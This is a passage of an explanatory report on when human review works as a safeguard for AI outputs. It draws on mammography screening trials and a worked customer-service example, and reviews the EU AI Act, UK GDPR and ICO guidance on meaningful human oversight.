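Before these trials, researchers had applied similar policies to stored mammograms. Larsen and colleagues tested 11 policies on the Norwegian images. The one most like the Swedish policy assigned one reader to mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 and two readers to those with higher scores. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a simulation of the same rule by Balta and colleagues, in which workload fell by 32.6% and radiologists missed none of the cancers they had originally detected. The simulation closest to the Spanish policy is in *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (2021), which used images from Córdoba.

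| Policy | Simulation | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| One reader for lower scores, two for higher | 35% fewer readings, almost the same detection, 7% fewer recalls | Sweden: 44% fewer readings, 29% higher detection, 8% more recalls (not significant) |
| No reader for low-risk images, using tomosynthesis (layered X-ray images) | 72.5% less work, similar detection, 16.7% fewer recalls | Spain: 65.5% less work, stable detection and recalls |
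| AI marks and scores help radiologists find cancers they would have missed | Up to 19% fewer interval cancers | Sweden: 12% fewer (not significant) |

The simulations came closest to the trial's results on workload. The first row understates the saving mainly because the Norwegian rule sent more images to two readers than the Swedish rule does. Under the Swedish rule, only images with a score of 10 get a second reader, and the AI is designed to give that score to about a tenth of images. That means 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%, compared with 44% in the trial.

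Predictions about recalls were less accurate. In Norway, radiologists had read the stored images without seeing AI scores, so the simulation could model the removal of one reader but not how the remaining reader would respond to a score. Lång and colleagues (2023) had expected the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The estimate of 19% fewer interval cancers was an upper limit because it assumed that radiologists would act on every visible cancer the AI had marked correctly. The trial's result is compatible with both a 19% reduction and no reduction.

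## Where human review fails as a safeguard, and what the law expects of it

Seeded errors and audits may show that reviewers keep missing one kind of error, however much time and training they get. More review won't catch these errors, because they lie above the ceiling of the catch curve. Nor will it help when reviewers notice an error but can't stop it in time or lack the authority to. In these cases, the company needs a different safeguard, alongside review or in place of it.

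### Errors that the reviewer cannot see

Suppose the AI tells a customer that the 30 days for a refund have run out because the parcel arrived on 3 May. The rule is right, but the AI misread the delivery record, and the parcel actually arrived on 13 May. A reviewer who sees the reply and the rule but not the record can't catch the mistake. The company could add the record to the reviewer's screen, but software can also compare the two dates without a reviewer, and can check all 10,000 replies instead of the 2,400 in the review queue.

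If a quarter of the company's errors are wrong dates or amounts, an automatic check against the records that catches 90% of them would stop about 68 errors a week without using reviewer time. Assuming the queue has the same mix of errors, reviewers would then receive about 140 errors instead of 180 and stop about 105 of them. Together, the check and the reviewers would stop about 172 errors a week, up from 135.

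The check has to use the original record, and it fails if that record is wrong. If a courier left the parcel at another house and marked it as delivered, only the customer knows it didn't arrive, so the company also needs an easy way for customers to object.

### An AI that knows more than the reviewer

*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from image patterns that no doctor can see. A doctor can't verify such a finding by looking at the image again. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the general problem that organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and then ask people to check the predictions.

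Reviewers who know less than the AI can make its outputs less accurate. Review improves accuracy only when (1 − q) × d > q × f, the condition given earlier. If the AI is right 98% of the time and reviewers catch 30% of its errors, review meets this condition only if reviewers introduce errors into fewer than 0.6% of its correct outputs.

A test that doesn't rely on the reviewer's knowledge works better. For example, a biopsy can confirm a tumour before surgery, and the hospital can compare the AI's past findings with what later happened to the patients. The hospital can also limit what the AI may do, so that a finding leads to a biopsy but never directly to an operation.

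### Outputs that take effect too soon

In a live chat, the customer reads the answer within seconds. An AI agent that can issue refunds may issue hundreds before anyone looks at the first one. A stop button then prevents only later refunds.

Suppose a fault makes the AI pay 100 undue refunds an hour, at 50 euros each. If someone notices after three hours, the company has lost 15,000 euros. But if each payment leaves the company's account a day after the AI approves it, staff can still cancel them all. Where customers can't wait a day, the company can instead cap the refunds that the AI may pay without approval at, say, 3,000 euros a day. It then loses at most 3,000 euros that day, even if nobody is watching. The cap also delays genuine refunds once the AI reaches it, so the company should set it somewhat above the total for a normal day.

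*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) calls this kind of limit "action control". Action control governs which tools an AI system may use and what it may do with them at the moment it acts, whereas ordinary access control governs only which data the system can reach.

None of this helps once a customer has acted on a chat answer, for example by buying a ticket. The company can then only compensate the customer, as Air Canada had to.

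### Reviewers who cannot refuse

Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient power, too little time to react and a lack of courage among the reasons human involvement fails. They cite Sterz and colleagues (2024), who argue that effective oversight requires a person who understands the system, has the power to intervene and the self-control to act on their own judgment, and shares the aims of the oversight.

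Suppose reviewers at the invented company notice 75% of the errors in the queue but block only 40% of those, because a manager complains whenever replies go out late. Their catch rate is then 30%, barely above 27%, the rate below which the policy loses money. If they noticed every error but still blocked only 40% of them, the catch rate would rise only to 40%.

The company can fix this by making a reviewer's refusal take effect automatically, so that the reply stays on hold until someone more senior releases it and records the reason. If the pressure comes from the top of the organisation, customers need to be able to appeal to someone outside it.

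### Many small errors

Suppose 4,000 replies a week offer compensation for late deliveries, and the AI makes each offer 2 euros too low. No single reply looks wrong enough to hold back, but customers lose 8,000 euros a week, more than the 7,500 euros of residual harm under the routed policy.

Reading replies one at a time is a poor way to find such a fault. Software can instead compare the total the AI offered with the total the rules required. Compensation also works well here, because the loss is a known sum and the records show who is owed it.

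Unequal treatment can also be hard to see in individual replies. If the AI gives goodwill vouchers to 60% of customers who write in English and 50% of those who write in other languages, each refusal may look reasonable. Comparing about 390 replies from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but someone would still have to check whether the two groups had similar complaints. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people.

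Someone who wants a harmful output to get through can also overload the reviewers deliberately. Limits enforced by software still work when that happens.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect. In London, for example, police officers believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, so more people were detained.

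According to Green, the requirement also makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and that the court's doubts return if it does.

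The invented company could make a similar mistake, adopting a harmful system because it overestimates how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose the AI saves 12,000 euros a week in staff time, and managers assume that reviewers who look at every reply catch 90% of the errors. They expect about 1,800 euros of residual harm and 3,600 euros of reviewer pay, which leaves a gain of about 6,600 euros a week. But at 43 seconds per reply, the residual harm is about 12,100 euros, so the company and its customers together lose about 3,700 euros a week.

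Green's third concern is blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin sees the driver's distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that rarely requires intervention. Social workers who use predictive software can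 be blamed for ignoring the data if they override it and a child comes to harm, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

### The case for keeping review

Some reasons for keeping a person involved don't depend on the catch rate. Suppose a customer asks for a refund two days late because she was in hospital. The AI correctly applies the 30-day rule and refuses, so a reviewer has no error to catch, but a person with the authority to make an exception can still help her. Green accepts that such cases need a person, citing the argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics or context. Htin also wants people to be a fail-safe in cases the AI was not built for.

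Review also gives the customer someone to appeal to and the company someone who can explain the decision. This doesn't have to shift the blame onto the reviewer. The ICO has warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). But responsibility within the company can be hard to assign. Chiodo and colleagues argue that passing work back and forth between a person and an AI makes the result easier to explain, but makes it harder to tell who is responsible for it.

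Defenders of review can also point to cases where it works. Green mentions an evaluation in which staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Defenders can also cite the Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists supported by AI found more cancers.

Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, because no record can settle the question when the judge decides. A reviewer who can see the refund rule and the customer's order can often tell whether a reply is right. Unreliable review can also be worth having, since the company's routed policy still has a net value of 900 euros a week with a catch rate of one third. The argument about false security is harder to answer because it applies to any organisation that relies on a catch rate it hasn't measured.

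Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than abolishing human review. A government agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however good the reviewers are.

Htin would rely on negligence law. The organisation using the AI would have to design the review around what people can do and train reviewers on the system's failures. If the AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard. Green and Htin both want organisations to do more than assign a person to review the outputs. They differ mainly on timing, since Green wants the evidence before the algorithm is used, while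 a negligence claim comes after someone has been harmed.

Htin builds on the Learned Hand formula, which some US courts use to decide negligence. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it omitted a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. When the precaution is human review, the expected loss should also be multiplied by the catch rate, as in the earlier condition c < (1 − q) × d × L. Otherwise a court could fault a company for omitting a review that would have prevented little harm.

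### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main rule on human oversight covers "high-risk" systems (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

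The article also names automation bias. Providers must help overseers stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, and a warning in the manual might satisfy this duty. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

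For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the organisations' own duties when they use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They may organise their own staff as they choose, and the article sets no minimum time per case.

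The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, partly because technical standards were late, so neither applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

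The invented company's replies about refunds and opening hours would probably not count as high-risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness.

### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions such as when the person has given explicit consent. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) links an 825 million euro fine for Uber to this article.

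The rule covers only decisions that are solely automated, so an organisation can try to avoid it by having someone approve every output. Official European guidance, which Green quotes, therefore requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

The UK has put this test into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules have been in force since 5 February 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. They are more permissive than the old ones, and Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. Organisations must still explain the logic and consequences of such decisions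 clearly. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) suggests this requirement may discourage many from using the new freedom.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published in March, explains what counts as meaningful. The reviewer should:

- have the authority and discretion to change the decision
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision
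- act before the decision takes effect, while a change is still possible

A human reviewer has to be involved in every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. Organisations should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

These criteria can conflict with a policy that reduces harm. Suppose the company's AI also decided whether to freeze customers' accounts for suspected fraud, and reviewers read only the riskiest 24% of those decisions. The other 76% would count as solely automated. UK law would generally allow that, but the company would have to let customers challenge the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The company might be tempted to avoid these duties by reviewing every decision quickly, but in the reply example, quick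 review of everything left far more residual harm than careful review of the riskiest cases. The draft guidance sets no minimum time for a review, but a reviewer with 43 seconds would struggle to consider all the relevant data.

How often reviewers disagree with the AI is also a poor test of whether their involvement is meaningful. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But 92.5% of the replies in the company's routed queue are correct, so even perfect reviewers would approve that many.

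Many organisations seem not to meet the standard. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also found that employers need more safeguards in recruitment than they appear to have, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

### US insurance regulators

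In the United States, most insurance is regulated by the states. Their regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, which each state can choose to issue. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI systems, with controls that match the risk to consumers. One factor in judging that risk is how much people are involved in the final decision. An insurer could therefore cite human review to justify lighter controls elsewhere, even if it has never measured what its reviewers catch. The bulletin discusses testing AI models for errors and bias, but has no similar provision for testing the reviewers.

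### Whether the law asks for evidence

None of these texts requires an organisation to show what share of errors its reviewers catch. Article 14 comes closest because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", which a provider probably could not demonstrate without a test. But it prescribes neither a test nor a minimum result. The Act calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could fill the gap.

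The most practical official advice is in the ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for data protection audits. The ICO expects organisations to document how they test the AI's accuracy, log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests, but only as an option, "mystery shopping", which resembles seeding errors. The organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

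According to the IAPP article, teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart, which shows who is supposed to review the AI's work. A regulator, or a court in a negligence case, could judge much better whether those people can do it from how many of 40 seeded errors they caught.
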